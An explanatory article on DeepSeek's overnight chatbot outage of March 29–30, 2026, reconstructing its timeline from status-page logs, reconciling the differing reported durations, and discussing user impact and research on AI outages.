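# DeepSeek's Chatbot Outage of March 29–30, 2026

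## What is DeepSeek's chatbot, and how are its outages recorded?

On the evening of Sunday, March 29, 2026, the chatbot of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek stopped working on the web and in its phone app. It came back late that night for about an hour, failed again, and did not recover for good until Monday morning. DeepSeek declared the fault fixed at 10:33 a.m. Beijing time and gave no cause. The outage lasted 7 to 13 hours, depending on what one counts. Baptista (2026), in *China's DeepSeek AI chatbot suffers longest outage since viral rise*, reported for Reuters that it was the chatbot's longest since the company became famous in early 2025. Before this outage, the public chat page had never had a major outage of more than two hours.

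### The company and its two services

DeepSeek, a startup in Hangzhou, builds large language models, which are AI systems that learn from huge amounts of text and write text in reply. It became well known for two of them, V3 and R1. V3, released in December 2024, is a general-purpose model. R1, released in January 2025, writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, which helps with mathematics, code and other problems that take several steps. Liao and Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek Comes Back Online After Overnight Outage in China*, credit R1 with strong reasoning at far lower running costs, and recall that the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called it an "AI Sputnik moment". Hugging Face's *One Year Since the "DeepSeek Moment"* (2026) traces much of the following year's progress in Chinese open AI to R1's release.

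DeepSeek published both models as open weights, files that anyone may download and run on their own machines. A company that runs R1 on its own servers can keep using it when DeepSeek's servers fail. Most people, however, first used the models through DeepSeek's free chatbot. By January 27, 2025, the app was at the top of the app-store charts, according to Fortune's *DeepSeek is the hottest new AI chatbot* (2025). Download figures for the first weeks differ. A compilation by the software vendor Panto AI lists 23 million in 19 days, from the app-data firm Sensor Tower, and 16 million in 18 days, from data that Bloomberg reported. The servers struggled, which DeepSeek blamed on a malicious attack. Neowin's *DeepSeek sees partial restoration of services after massive DDoS attack* suggested that the number of new sign-ups had also contributed.

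The chatbot is one of two ways to use the models on DeepSeek's own machines. The other is the API, an interface through which other companies' software sends requests to the models and gets answers back. Developers pay for the API according to how much text the models process, while the chatbot is free. After an outage hit both services in October 2026, DeepSeek offered compensation based on each user's API spending in the week before, with sums ranging from a few Chinese cents to more than 1,000 yuan (about $149), according to Yicai's *DeepSeek Offers Compensation After Nearly Five-Hour Outage* (2026). People who used only the free chatbot would get nothing under this formula.

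The web chat service and the API can also fail separately. Pingoru's *DeepSeek incident* (2026) lists only the web chat service as affected in the incident that ran through the night of March 29–30. In January 2025, the API had day-long outages.

DeepSeek had not yet taken outside funding when its chatbot went down in March 2026. It closed its first external round, of roughly 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion), in June 2026, according to Sacra, which researches private companies. The free service remained under strain after the funding. In mid-November 2026, users encountered new restrictions on long conversations, which DeepSeek attributed to limited capacity, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek users report chat limits as the service cites capacity constraints* (2026).

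### How many people use it

Reports of the outage gave different figures for the chatbot's audience. Liao and Liu give 135 million monthly active users in December 2025, second among Chinese AI apps to ByteDance's Doubao, which had 226 million. Their figures come from QuestMobile, a Chinese research firm that measures app use. Jungco (2026), in *DeepSeek Outage Shakes AI Service Used by 355M Worldwide*, gives more than 355 million users as of February 2026, citing the South China Morning Post.

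A monthly active user is someone who opened the app at least once in the month. Jungco does not define the 355 million. They could be people who used the chatbot in February or everyone who had ever opened an account, which would be a much larger group.

Geography probably accounts for some of the gap as well. QuestMobile's reports cover the mobile internet in China, but DeepSeek also has users abroad. In a January 2026 report carried by LexisNexis, Microsoft researchers found that people were using it in Russia, Belarus, Cuba and parts of Africa. Other people use the chatbot in a browser and never install the app. There may be many of them, since the venture capital firm a16z ranked DeepSeek fourth in the world among generative AI websites in March 2026, according to CnTechPost's *Chinese AI giant DeepSeek recovers from unexpected 12-hour crash* (2026).

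Growth between December and February is a poor explanation for the gap between 135 million and 355 million users. CnTechPost reports that QuestMobile counted 145 million DeepSeek users in the third quarter of 2025, and QuestMobile's count had fallen to 135 million by December. All of China's AI apps together had 499 million monthly users by May 2026, according to TechNode's *QuestMobile* (2026), so 355 million on the same measure would have been about 70% of that later total.

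Website traffic is a third measure, and it counts visits rather than people, so one person who opens the site every day adds about thirty visits a month. Panto AI gives 350.8 million visits to DeepSeek's site in March 2026, and EqualOcean cites 525 million for February 2025, at the height of the rush. The March count is close to the figure of 355 million users, so someone may have mistaken visits for users, but nothing in these sources confirms it. For the number of people who might have noticed the outage, 135 million a month is the safer figure, though it leaves out an unknown number outside China and on the web.

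In September 2026, the average DeepSeek user opened the app 65.9 times and spent 136.7 minutes in it, according to QuestMobile figures in 金融界's *豆包、DeepSeek分居月人均使用频次和时长首位，QuestMobile报告称AI入口大战接近尾声* (2026). That is a little over two visits a day, of about two minutes each. The average time per user was the longest of any app in the sample, including Doubao. If habits were similar in March, an outage that ran from Sunday evening into Monday morning would have affected a large share of regular users.

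### How a status page works

Most of what the public knows about the outage's timing comes from DeepSeek's status page, where the company logs faults and their repair. Pingoru's *Is DeepSeek down?* notes that the page ran on Statuspage, a product of the software company Atlassian. Atlassian's *What is Statuspage?* describes the two things such a page tracks.

One is the component, a part of the service that users depend on. DeepSeek's page had two in the spring of 2026, "API Service" and "Web Chat Service", and DeepSeek logged faults in the phone app under the second. Each component carries a label for its present condition. In good times this is "operational", and "under maintenance" covers planned work. Three more labels describe trouble. Companies draw the lines between them for themselves, but GitHub, the code-hosting company, publishes definitions that give a fair idea of common practice,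 along with the share of the time that it counts as downtime:

| Label | Meaning at GitHub | Share counted as downtime |
|---|---|---|
| Degraded performance | The service works, but slowly or with occasional errors | 0% |
| Partial outage | A significant part fails for a meaningful number of users | 30% |
| Major outage | The service fails for most or all users | 100% |

The page also logs each fault as an incident, which passes through up to four stages: "investigating" while staff look for the cause, "identified" once they have found it, "monitoring" when they have applied a fix and are watching the result, and "resolved" when they close the case. An incident on the evening of March 29 went through all four. According to Pulsetic's copy of the log, *DeepSeek Status · History · Incident #718* (2026), DeepSeek began investigating at 9:35 p.m., had identified the problem by 10:28, was monitoring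 a fix at 11:08 and closed the incident at 11:23. DeepSeek did not name the problem in those entries.

Staff assign stages to incidents and labels to components, and can change one without changing the other. An incident may stay open for hours after the service has recovered, or begin under a mild label that staff later raise. The length of an incident can therefore differ from the length of a "major outage" during the same event. Pulsetic's *DeepSeek Status · History · Incident #703* (2026) shows that the overnight incident was open for 10 hours and 13 minutes. Baptista, working from the same status page, reported a "major outage" of 7 hours and 13 minutes, and both figures could be correct.

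An incident can stay open for much longer than the downtime it adds to the record. In February 2025, DeepSeek opened an incident titled "degraded performance" and left it open for 18 days, with a note that it was working to optimize the system, according to IsDown's *Outage in DeepSeek* (2025). If the components were labeled "degraded performance" throughout, the incident added no downtime under Statuspage's rules.

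### From minutes to availability

Atlassian's *Display historical uptime of components* gives the rule by which Statuspage turns labels into a percentage. It adds the minutes of major outage (M) to 30% of the minutes of partial outage (P) and divides by all the minutes in the period (T). Availability, the share of time for which the service works, is what remains:

availability = 1 − (M + 0.3 × P) / T

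The downtime recorded for an incident depends on its label as well as its length. Ten hours of major outage count as ten hours of downtime, ten hours of partial outage count as three, and ten hours of degraded performance count as none.

Engineers usually describe availability by the number of nines in the percentage. A service with 99% availability can be down for 7.2 hours in a 30-day month, or about 88 hours a year. At 99.9%, it can be down for 43 minutes a month, or 8 hours and 46 minutes a year. In the terms for its cloud products, Atlassian gives the example of one hour of downtime in a 30-day month, which is 0.139% of the time and puts the service below 99.9%.

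The two measurements of the overnight incident put the chat service's availability for March on either side of 99%, assuming it had no other downtime that month. Out of the month's 744 hours, counting only the 7 hours and 13 minutes of "major outage" gives 99.03%, and counting the whole 10 hours and 13 minutes gives 98.63%. Even the shorter figure would use up more than four-fifths of the downtime that 99.9% availability allows in a year.

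### Who writes the log, and who copies it

Statuspage does no monitoring of its own. A company can connect its own monitoring tools, but it decides what appears on its page and can later edit the downtime shown for past days. *Can uptime be misleading?* (Hendrix, 2024) describes a firm with two years of perfect uptime. Jesse Klein of Atlassian's support team replied that companies commonly set a threshold for what is worth reporting, and that Atlassian does not recommend Statuspage to customers whose contracts promise a level of uptime. Klein also thought that users would soon catch a company that faked its page. That is reasonable for a ten-hour failure seen by millions of people, but less convincing for failures of a few minutes or for the exact moment when a bad slowdown became a major outage.

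DeepSeek's log is therefore good evidence of what the company acknowledged and when, but the fault may have started earlier, and service may have returned for some users before others.

Most of the outside websites that seem to offer a check on DeepSeek's log only copy it. DeepSeek's staff misspelled "abnormal" as "Agnormal" in the English title of the overnight incident, and Pulsetic, Pingoru and IsDown's *Outage in DeepSeek* (2026) all reproduce the misspelling. Their agreement on the times therefore doesn't independently confirm them. Pulsetic gives the start as 12:20 a.m. on March 30 in Beijing time, which is the same moment as Pingoru's 4:20 p.m. on March 29 in UTC.

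The trackers' own additions need more care. IsDown puts a summary marked "AI Generated" above its copy of each incident. According to its summary of the evening incident of March 29, DeepSeek identified "a server overload problem", but DeepSeek's entries don't mention one. The phrase may be a guess based on users' "server busy" messages, and it is not evidence of the cause. AI-generated summaries on news sites can also be unreliable. The one beside Caixin's *DeepSeek Goes Out for 10 Hours Amid China's AI Demand Surge* (2026) dates a national statistic to March 2024, while the timeline lower on the same page dates it to March 2026.

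The trackers' percentages can be just as unreliable. Maxim AI's *Is DeepSeek Down?* gives the web chat service "87.778% uptime" over 90 days, which is exactly 79 days out of 90. The site most likely counted each of the other 11 days as entirely lost because of an incident, however short. Pingoru overstates uptime instead. Its page gives DeepSeek 100% uptime over 90 days, beside a note that it last checked 172 days ago. Pingoru's *DeepSeek Outage History* lists no incidents from June to early November 2026, but Yicai's *DeepSeek Suffers Nearly Five-Hour AI Service Outage* (2026) reported that both the chatbot and the API were down for nearly five hours on October 15.

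DeepSeek's status page has changed since March. By late November 2026 it had a separate component for the API of one model, V4 Pro, according to IsAIDownNow's *DeepSeek problems on 25 November 2026* (2026). Fault counts per component from the spring and autumn are therefore not directly comparable.

A few sources test the service themselves. IsAIDownNow's *Is DeepSeek Down Right Now?* combines the official log with visitors' reports and its own check every minute. The check only establishes that DeepSeek's servers respond to a request, which they could do even while the chatbot failed to answer questions. For March 29–30, reporters ran a better test by opening the chatbot and trying to use it. Yicai's reporters got a message telling them to check their network and try again. In Caixin's tests, the disruption lasted more than 10 hours.

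## What happened that night, and how long was the chatbot down?

DeepSeek announced three fixes during the night, and only the last one held. The first and last notices were almost 13 hours apart. The chatbot was probably down for nine and a half to twelve of those hours. It clearly came back for a while before midnight and may have done so again around 2 a.m.

Pulsetic's copies of the two incident logs contain eleven entries. In Beijing time, they run as follows:

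| Time | Stage | What DeepSeek posted | Time to next entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:35 p.m. | Investigating | First incident opened | 53 min |
| 10:28 p.m. | Identified | Problem found, fix on its way | 40 min |
| 11:08 p.m. | Monitoring | Fix in place | 15 min |
| 11:23 p.m. | Resolved | First incident closed | 57 min |
| 12:20 a.m. | Investigating | Second incident opened | 16 min |
| 12:36 a.m. | Investigating | Still looking | 48 min |
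| 1:24 a.m. | Monitoring | Fix in place | 52 min |
| 2:16 a.m. | Investigating | Looking again | 6 h 57 min |
| 9:13 a.m. | Monitoring | Fix in place | 1 h 20 min |
| 10:33 a.m. | Monitoring | Still watching | under 1 min |
| 10:33 a.m. | Resolved | Second incident closed | – |

### Sunday evening

The first incident looks like an ordinary repair, although the fault may have begun before DeepSeek acknowledged it at 9:35 p.m. Caixin dates the first complaints on social media only to "Sunday evening". StatusGator, which sells early warnings of outages, gives DeepSeek's status page a "C" for accuracy in *DeepSeek Status*, the grade for an average delay of 30 to 120 minutes. A delay of that length would mean the chatbot started to fail between 7:35 and 9:05 p.m.

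That is a weak reason to move the start time. The rating dates from late 2026, and the two recent delays that StatusGator gives were 8 and 17 minutes. StatusGator also describes DeepSeek as a search engine for the dark web, so nobody seems to have checked the page very carefully. Its list of ten recent disruptions is more useful, as it suggests what the official log may miss. DeepSeek never acknowledged seven of them, including one that lasted almost three and a half hours.

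### The night

DeepSeek opened a second incident 57 minutes after closing the first. It announced a fix at 1:24 a.m. but was investigating again by 2:16, evidently because staff had stopped trusting the fix. The chatbot may have worked for some or all of the 52 minutes in between, but the log doesn't show whether it did. Of the 23 incidents in Pingoru's list, which runs from November 2025 to May 2026, this is the only one that went back from "monitoring" to "investigating".

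DeepSeek then posted nothing for almost seven hours, more than half the length of the disruption. Staff may have spent that time on one repair or several. At 9:13 a.m. they announced the fix that lasted.

The second incident has no "identified" entry. DeepSeek also skipped that stage on December 11 and 14, 2025, when it repaired outages of the chatbot and the API in about half an hour each. The missing entry is therefore poor evidence that staff put both overnight fixes in place without being sure what was wrong, though that is possible.

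The wording of the entries is no help either. Six stock sentences, such as "We are currently investigating this issue", make up every entry in all 23 incidents. DeepSeek did not describe what had failed, what the three fixes were, how many users had lost the service or whether every request was failing. Nor did it connect the second incident to the first, so even the idea that one fault ran through the whole night is a guess. (What the log implies about the cause is a matter for a later section.)

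The incident titles understate how bad things were. DeepSeek described the overnight incident in its Chinese title as 性能异常, "abnormal performance". It had used the same phrase eleven days earlier for a ten-minute fault, translating it as "degraded performance". But the overnight incident and the one on Sunday evening are both rated "critical", the highest rating.

The rating is the better guide, because Statuspage calculates it from the labels on the components an incident affects. According to Atlassian's *Top-level status and incident impact calculations*, an incident is "critical" when all of those components are in major outage, and "major" when all are in partial outage. Both incidents affected only the web chat service, so its label must have been "major outage" at some point in each, unless staff set the rating by hand, which Statuspage allows. The rating does not show how long the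 service kept that label.

### When did it end?

DeepSeek closed the second incident at 10:33 a.m., 80 minutes after the last fix at 9:13 and in the same minute it posted that it was still monitoring. CnTechPost reports that all core functions returned at around 10 a.m., but no entry in the log matches that time. The newsletter datayuan, in *DeepSeek service experiences a major disruption*, treats the 9:13 fix as the end of the outage. Many users could probably use the chatbot again before DeepSeek officially closed the incident.

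DeepSeek monitored its last fix more than five times as long as it had monitored the one on Sunday evening. If staff had kept the first incident open for 80 minutes after the 11:08 p.m. fix, it would still have been open at 12:20 a.m., when the chatbot was failing again. The log would then probably have shown a single incident of almost 13 hours. It shows two because DeepSeek closed the first one early, so the split is little evidence of whether there were one or two faults.

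### The days after

The chat service had another fault about 30 hours later. Pulsetic's *DeepSeek Status · History · Incident #686* (2026) records that DeepSeek began investigating at 5:02 p.m. on Tuesday, March 31, was still investigating at 5:35, and closed the incident at 6:05 without mentioning a fix. The incident's title refers to degraded performance of both the website and the API, but Pingoru lists only the web chat service as affected. The incident is rated "major", which under Atlassian's rule points to a partial outage, one level worse than the degraded performance in the title.

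A shorter fault followed on Friday, April 3. According to Pulsetic's *DeepSeek Status · History · Incident #672* (2026), DeepSeek opened that incident at 4:36 p.m., had a fix in place three minutes later and closed it at 4:50. It was rated "minor", which fits a slowdown. DeepSeek did not link either fault to the overnight outage.

### Why the published lengths differ

Reporters started and stopped the clock at different entries. The log supports at least these counts:

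| What one counts | Length |
|---|---|
| First notice (9:35 p.m.) to last (10:33 a.m.) | 12 h 58 min |
| The two incidents added together | 12 h |
| First notice to the last fix (9:13 a.m.) | 11 h 38 min |
| The overnight incident alone | 10 h 13 min |
| Only the time when no fix was in place | 9 h 34 min |

The chatbot was down for **about 13 hours** if the night is counted as one outage, as Liao and Liu do in Yicai. They report that DeepSeek acknowledged the outage at 9:35 p.m. and resolved it at 10:33 a.m. They give no total, but the two times are 12 hours and 58 minutes apart. That includes the 57 minutes from 11:23 p.m. to 12:20 a.m. during which DeepSeek considered the chatbot repaired.

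The chatbot was down for **about 12 hours**. Pulsetic lists the first incident at 1 hour and 47 minutes and the second at 10 hours and 13 minutes, a total of exactly 12 hours. (Adding up the times in the log can give a minute more because the timestamps leave out seconds.) CnTechPost reported "nearly 12 hours", but its own account runs from 9:35 p.m. to around 10 a.m., which is almost twelve and a half hours. It may have counted only to the 9:13 a.m. fix, as datayuan's account does, but it doesn't explain how it reached its figure.

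Chinascope's *DeepSeek Down for Over 12 Hours without Being Repaired* summarizes a report by East Money, a financial news site in Shanghai. At 9:35 a.m., twelve hours after the first notice, the last fix had been in place for 22 minutes, but DeepSeek did not close the incident for another hour. East Money may well have counted the hours while the status page still showed an open incident, which would explain the headline.

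Caixin reported an outage of **more than 10 hours** based on its own tests, which makes this figure more valuable than the durations taken from the status page. Caixin does not say when its tests began or ended, or whether it subtracted the break before midnight. The figure is close to the overnight incident's 10 hours and 13 minutes, but this may be a coincidence, since Caixin's account begins on Sunday evening.

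In Caixin's AI-generated timeline, the service came back briefly "shortly after midnight". This conflicts with the log, the better source here, in which the first recovery was over by 12:20 a.m. and the next fix came at 1:24.

For users, the outage lasted 12 hours, not counting the gap between the two incidents. If the chatbot also worked whenever a fix was in place, including the 80 minutes before the official close, the total falls to 9 hours and 34 minutes. Caixin's figure is between these two. Even the lower figure could be slightly too high, because some requests may have succeeded while staff were looking for the fault.

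### Where do 7 hours and 13 minutes come from?

The shortest published length, 7 hours and 13 minutes, is the hardest to explain. According to Baptista, the "major outage" lasted that long, from the early hours of Monday until 10:33 a.m. An unbroken outage of that length would have begun at 3:20 a.m., but the log has no entry at that time, and DeepSeek had already been investigating again for more than an hour.

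A start at 3:20 isn't impossible, since labels and incident entries can change separately. But it would mean that staff left the chat service under a milder label when they reopened the investigation, then raised the label an hour later without posting anything.

Two separate stretches explain the figure better. From 12:20 to 12:36 a.m. is 16 minutes, and from 2:16 to 9:13 a.m. is 6 hours and 57 minutes. Together they come to 7 hours and 13 minutes:

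16 + 417 = 433 minutes = 7 h 13 min

No other combination of the intervals between the night's entries adds up to 433 minutes. On this reading, staff labeled the chat service "major outage" when they opened the incident and switched to a milder label at 12:36 a.m. They returned to "major outage" at 2:16, after the first overnight fix failed, and lowered the label again with the last fix at 9:13.

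Statuspage could easily add those two stretches together. Atlassian's instructions describe a display of each component's daily outage time in hours and minutes, which wouldn't show the gap between separate stretches. A daily total would also explain why Baptista's figure leaves out Sunday evening, since the whole second incident fell on Monday in Beijing. The Reuters story would then have combined the component's total for Monday with the time DeepSeek closed the incident, although the "major outage" itself had ended 80 minutes earlier.

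This is an inference from arithmetic, and the exact match is weaker evidence than it seems. The three excluded stretches last 48, 52 and 80 minutes, which add up to exactly three hours. A three-hour error, such as a misread clock or a mistyped digit, would turn the incident's 10 hours and 13 minutes into the same 7 hours and 13 minutes. DeepSeek could also have edited the total by hand.

### A trace of the component record

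The daily record for the web chat service would show whether Reuters copied the total correctly. The closest substitute is a blog article, EgoistAI's *DeepSeek's API Status Page*, which reports that DeepSeek's page in late April 2026 listed 90-day uptime of 99.52% for the web chat service and 99.95% for the API.

EgoistAI is generally a poor source. A machine evidently wrote the article, which opens with the leftover line "Now I'll write the article" and dates R1's rise to January 2026, a year late. But the article's two percentages can be tested by applying Statuspage's formula to the incidents in Pingoru's list.

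In the 90 days before late April, the API had one incident rated above "minor", a 63-minute "critical" one on April 22. Ninety days have 129,600 minutes, so the formula gives 99.95% uptime, matching the article's figure.

Five incidents count for the web chat service. The calculation below counts the full length of each "critical" incident as a major outage and of each "major" incident as a partial outage, except for the overnight incident, where it uses the Reuters figure. "Minor" incidents add nothing to the total.

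| Incident | Rating | Length | Downtime counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 5 | Critical | 44 min | 44 min |
| March 10 | Major | 76 min | 23 min |
| March 29, evening | Critical | 107 min | 107 min |
| March 30, overnight | Critical | 613 min | 433 min |
| March 31 | Major | 63 min | 19 min |
| Total | | | 626 min |

That total gives an uptime of 99.52%, which again matches. Uptime would have been 99.38% if the overnight incident had counted as a major outage for its full 10 hours and 13 minutes, or 99.48% if the remaining three hours had counted as a partial outage. The milder label was therefore probably "degraded performance", which adds no downtime.

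Two invented percentages would be unlikely to both match the log to a hundredth of a percent. So DeepSeek's page most likely showed the 7 hours and 13 minutes, and an error by Reuters is hard to believe. The calculation still assumes that the labels on the other four incidents did not change while the incidents were open. It also doesn't show whether there were two periods of major outage, a single one that began at 3:20 a.m., or a total that DeepSeek had edited, because all three give 433 minutes.

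The original record may no longer be public. In March the component was called 网页对话服务 (Web Chat Service), but IsAIDownNow's *DeepSeek problems on 3 December 2026* (2026) lists the affected component as 对话服务 (Chatservice). If DeepSeek created a new component rather than renaming the old one, the new component's history would by default begin on the day of the change. A copy of the status page saved in the spring could confirm the total for March 30. Confirming the two stretches would require the times when staff changed the label, which only DeepSeek is likely to have.

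## What did users lose, and how did they react?

Users lost access to the chatbot for Sunday night and part of Monday morning. Some probably also lost unsent text and half-finished answers, but there is no good evidence that anyone permanently lost stored conversations. People complained loudly on social media, although most of the outage fell outside working hours in China and abroad.

### What people saw

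According to Liao and Liu, some users got "server busy" notices, while for others the web page or app did not respond at all. CnTechPost reports that people could not start new chats or were suddenly disconnected. Yicai's reporters got a message telling them to check their network and try again, which was misleading because the fault was DeepSeek's.

TechCentral.ie's *DeepSeek endures significant international outage* (2026) describes a more complete outage, in which users couldn't open the web page at all. That can't have been true for everyone all night, because some users saw a "server busy" notice, which the page can only display once it has loaded.

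The timing of the outage limited the harm. In China, the last fix came at 9:13 a.m. on Monday, just after a 9 a.m. start to the working day. The 13-hour outage ran from 4:35 p.m. on Sunday to 5:33 a.m. on Monday in Moscow, and fell entirely on Sunday in New York. TechCentral.ie mentions considerable concern among users worldwide but gives no examples.

A typical user, who opened the app about twice a day in September, may have missed only one visit. The outage would have been far more disruptive for a student with a thesis chapter due Monday morning.

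### From patience to jokes

On Monday, "DeepSeek崩了" ("DeepSeek has crashed") topped the trending list on Weibo, a Chinese microblogging site, according to datayuan, which doesn't say how many people posted. The shorter outage in October, which lasted nearly five hours, also reached the list, as did another in early November, according to the *China Newsweek* (中国新闻周刊) article *一个月崩了8次，活儿都没法干了* (2026).

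Users' mood soured as the night went on, according to Chinascope's summary of East Money's report. They were understanding and supportive at first, then demanded "give me back my productivity", and finally asked whether DeepSeek's staff had run away, a joke about businesses whose owners vanish when things go wrong. This order is plausible, since DeepSeek posted nothing between 2:16 and 9:13 a.m. and many people would have wanted the chatbot again when they got up. But the summary includes no times for the three stages and no count of posts.

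Some users defended DeepSeek. Liao and Liu quote one who said that demand was too great and that people who kept clicking "Retry" were making the repair harder.

The most quoted post came from a user who realized during the outage that "I no longer knew how to work without it". Jungco, citing the South China Morning Post, presents this single post, which may be partly a joke, as a sign of how deeply the chatbot has entered people's working routines. Research on how such outages affect people's work has found more mixed results.

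### Was any work lost?

One report, published by the technology site PChome on March 30, said that the outage interrupted people who were writing theses, code and plans, and that some of them lost unsaved content. The Chinese portal Sina reposted it in July (新浪网, *DeepSeek服务突发大规模宕机，故障超12小时，现已修复*, 2026). PChome does not say how many people lost content, name any of them or explain what "unsaved" means in a chatbot.

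The report also seems to have been written within 80 minutes of the last fix, because it describes DeepSeek as still monitoring the results, and that monitoring ended at 10:33 a.m. That was very early to know whether missing text was permanently lost.

"Lost content" could mean any of three things, and the evidence for each is different.

**Text typed but not sent.** A draft in the message box exists only on the user's device until the user sends it, so reloading the page may erase it unless the site or browser has kept a copy. Reloading is the obvious thing to do when a chatbot stops responding, so this very likely happened to some people. This kind of loss also best fits PChome's word "unsaved". Retyping would usually take a few minutes, or more for a long text.

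**Answers cut off midway.** Chatbots send their answers piece by piece, so a broken connection leaves the user with only the first part. The sudden disconnections that CnTechPost reports would have had this effect. The user can copy what has arrived and ask again later, but the second answer will rarely be worded like the first, which is a nuisance for someone halfway through a long piece of code. This loss is the best documented of the three, though no report gives the number of answers cut off.

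**Stored conversations.** The most serious possibility is that people lost old chats, which may hold weeks of drafts and notes. But an outage can also make chats unreachable without deleting them. DeepSeek had a clear case of this on May 13, 2025. At 6:31 p.m., DeepSeek (2025) wrote in its log that the chatbot was working again, but that chat histories might fail to load and users could not log back in for the time being. By 6:55 it reported that all systems had returned to normal. DeepSeek didn't mention the histories again in the log, but nothing there suggests that it had lost them.

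That incident shows that the chat function and stored histories can fail separately. A user who saw an empty history that evening in May could easily have thought their chats were gone, though they were probably back within half an hour. The same may have happened in March 2026, but DeepSeek's entries for that night do not mention histories or logins.

None of the press reports quotes anyone whose conversations had disappeared, and none follows up on whether missing histories returned. Mass deletion is unlikely, because if even one user in a thousand had permanently lost conversations, that would have been about 135,000 people in China alone, and some of them would surely have complained for days. The public record could not rule out a few individual losses.

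### Who could carry on?

Companies that used DeepSeek's API in their software probably had no disruption overnight, since DeepSeek's log lists only the web chat service as affected.

Two reports say the outage also affected developers, but neither names one. Digital Rights Foundation's *DeepSeek Chatbot Faces Longest Outage Amid Growing AI Reliance* (2026) states that it affected developers who rely on the API. Jungco writes more loosely that it disrupted developers who use DeepSeek's tools. The foundation's short notice closely follows the Reuters story, which the foundation may have misread. In the version that The Express Tribune (2026) carried, Reuters mentions the API only to recall its day-long outages in January 2025, and contrasts these with the record of the public chat page. Jungco's wording could be correct even if the API worked all night, because many developers also write code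 with the ordinary chatbot.

The API's uptime figure from late April supports DeepSeek's log. The April 22 incident accounts for almost all the downtime in that figure, so the API can't have had a recorded outage of several hours on March 29–30, though it could still have been slow.

This made the March outage less disruptive for businesses than a shorter outage of both the website and the API would have been. An engineer on a large Chinese company's AI model team, speaking to 中国新闻周刊 under a pseudonym, said that products built on the model stop working when both fail together. Both failed on a weekday morning in October, and Yicai reported serious trouble for some developers and companies.

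People who used only the free chatbot could switch to a rival such as Doubao, or use a DeepSeek model on another company's machines, since anyone may host the open weights. One route to such hosts is OpenRouter, a platform that offers many companies' models through one interface. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash was the most used model on OpenRouter in the week of October 19–25, 2026, with 33.6 trillion tokens (pieces of text of about a word or less), according to 中国新闻周刊. That total comes from half a year after the outage and may include requests that OpenRouter passed on to DeepSeek's own API, but it does show that many people reach DeepSeek's models without opening its chatbot. Jungco describes users "scrambling for alternatives" in March, but there are no figures for how many found one.

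A user who switches to another host gets the same kind of model but starts with an empty chat. The original chat service, not the model, stores earlier messages and sends them to the model again with each new question. On the new host, the user has to paste in any context the model needs. Anyone whose only copy of a draft was in DeepSeek's chat history could paste it in only if the history still opened. Uploaded files don't transfer either, and the other host may run a different version of the model or lack the chatbot's web search.

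People who kept their own copies of their drafts could switch within minutes, while those whose work was stored only in the chatbot had to wait.

### What happens to people's work when a chatbot fails?

Nobody seems to have measured how this outage affected people's work, but several researchers have used outages of other AI services as natural experiments. Users do not choose when an outage happens, so a change in their behavior during one is probably due to losing the tool.

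*Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025) examined how ChatGPT outages affected the US stock market. It used eight major outages that occurred during trading hours between February and August 2023, according to Chong's *Generative AI and the stock market*. The outages lasted from 18 minutes to four hours. Trading volume fell by roughly 10% of its average level, and fell most for companies that had just published news. The drop began only about half an hour into an outage. This suggests investors were using ChatGPT to digest information before they traded, not to place trades.

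The effect was stronger for companies with many short-term institutional investors among their owners, but ordinary investors also reacted. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He, 2026) compared ordinary investors' trading in five-minute intervals inside and outside ChatGPT outages. During outages, their trading volume fell by 5.6% and the number of trades by 6.3%. The result held when the study excluded outages shorter than half an hour, and a placebo test found no effect.

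These percentages don't apply to DeepSeek's outage. American exchanges were closed throughout. Chinese exchanges open at 9:30 a.m., 17 minutes after the last fix, so at most an hour of trading took place while the incident was still open.

A study of software is a closer match, because it follows people's output for days after an outage. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, compiled a registry of 5,868 AI outages and combined it with records from Ethereum, a public blockchain on which people run automated trading programs. The blockchain records both when someone releases a new program and when existing programs trade. Wu estimated how an eight-hour outage at OpenAI or Anthropic changes the number of accounts that release new trading programs:

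| Day | Accounts releasing new programs (usual rate = 1) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Day of the outage | 0.67 | 0.49–0.92 |
| One day later | 0.82 | 0.57–1.17 |
| Two days later | 0.66 | 0.51–0.86 |
| Three days later | 1.23 | 0.90–1.69 |

Programs already in use kept trading at their normal rate, as expected if people need the AI to write the software but not to run it. The same people kept releasing other kinds of programs at about the usual rate, so the outages are less likely to have merely fallen on quiet days.

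Over the four days, about 15% of the usual releases were missing. The first three days fell short by 0.85 of a normal day's releases, and the third day after the outage made up roughly a quarter of that shortfall (0.23 of a normal day's releases). This rebound is uncertain because its interval includes 1, the normal level. More releases may have been made up later, but the estimate doesn't cover later days.

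DeepSeek's overnight incident lasted close to eight hours, but the comparison has limits. Wu counted failures of APIs and coding tools, so a failure of the chat page alone would probably not qualify. Wu also studied a small group of programmers, while DeepSeek's users include schoolchildren and people looking for recipes. An outage that begins on a Sunday evening in China also interrupts less work than one that begins on a weekday morning.

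Wu also cites a study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues that bears on the user who no longer knew how to work. Customer-support agents who had used an AI assistant for several months kept their faster pace even when it was down, apparently because they had learned its methods. Support agents handle similar questions repeatedly, so they can learn the answers. Someone who asks DeepSeek for new text or code each time may learn much less from it and would miss it more.

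## What was happening at DeepSeek and its rivals at the time?

The outage ended 25 days before DeepSeek released V4, its first new generation of models in more than a year. Demand for AI was growing fast in China, and several competitors were limiting use or raising prices because they had too little computing power. DeepSeek probably had too little as well, but articles most often support this with an almost certainly wrong claim that its computing power grew 8.3% while its users grew by two-thirds.

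### The wait for V4

DeepSeek's newest model in March was V3.2, released in December 2025, according to *DeepSeek V4* (Willison, 2026). Speculation about V4 had begun in January. Some analysts expected its release at the start of the Lunar New Year, according to *China's DeepSeek rolls out a long-anticipated update of its AI model* (Chan and O'Brien, 2026). The new year began on February 17, but DeepSeek released nothing then.

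DeepSeek's competitor Alibaba had already launched a next-generation model by February 16, hoping to win holiday users and the lead in open models, according to a headline beside CnTechPost's *Chinese AI star DeepSeek targets late Apr for V4 model release* (2026). ByteDance and Tencent, two other competitors, also released models around the holiday.

DeepSeek made one significant change in February. Baptista reports that it expanded V3's context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once, to a million tokens. That is about 750,000 words, by the conversion in Gordon's *DeepSeek unveils its newest model at rock-bottom prices* (2026).

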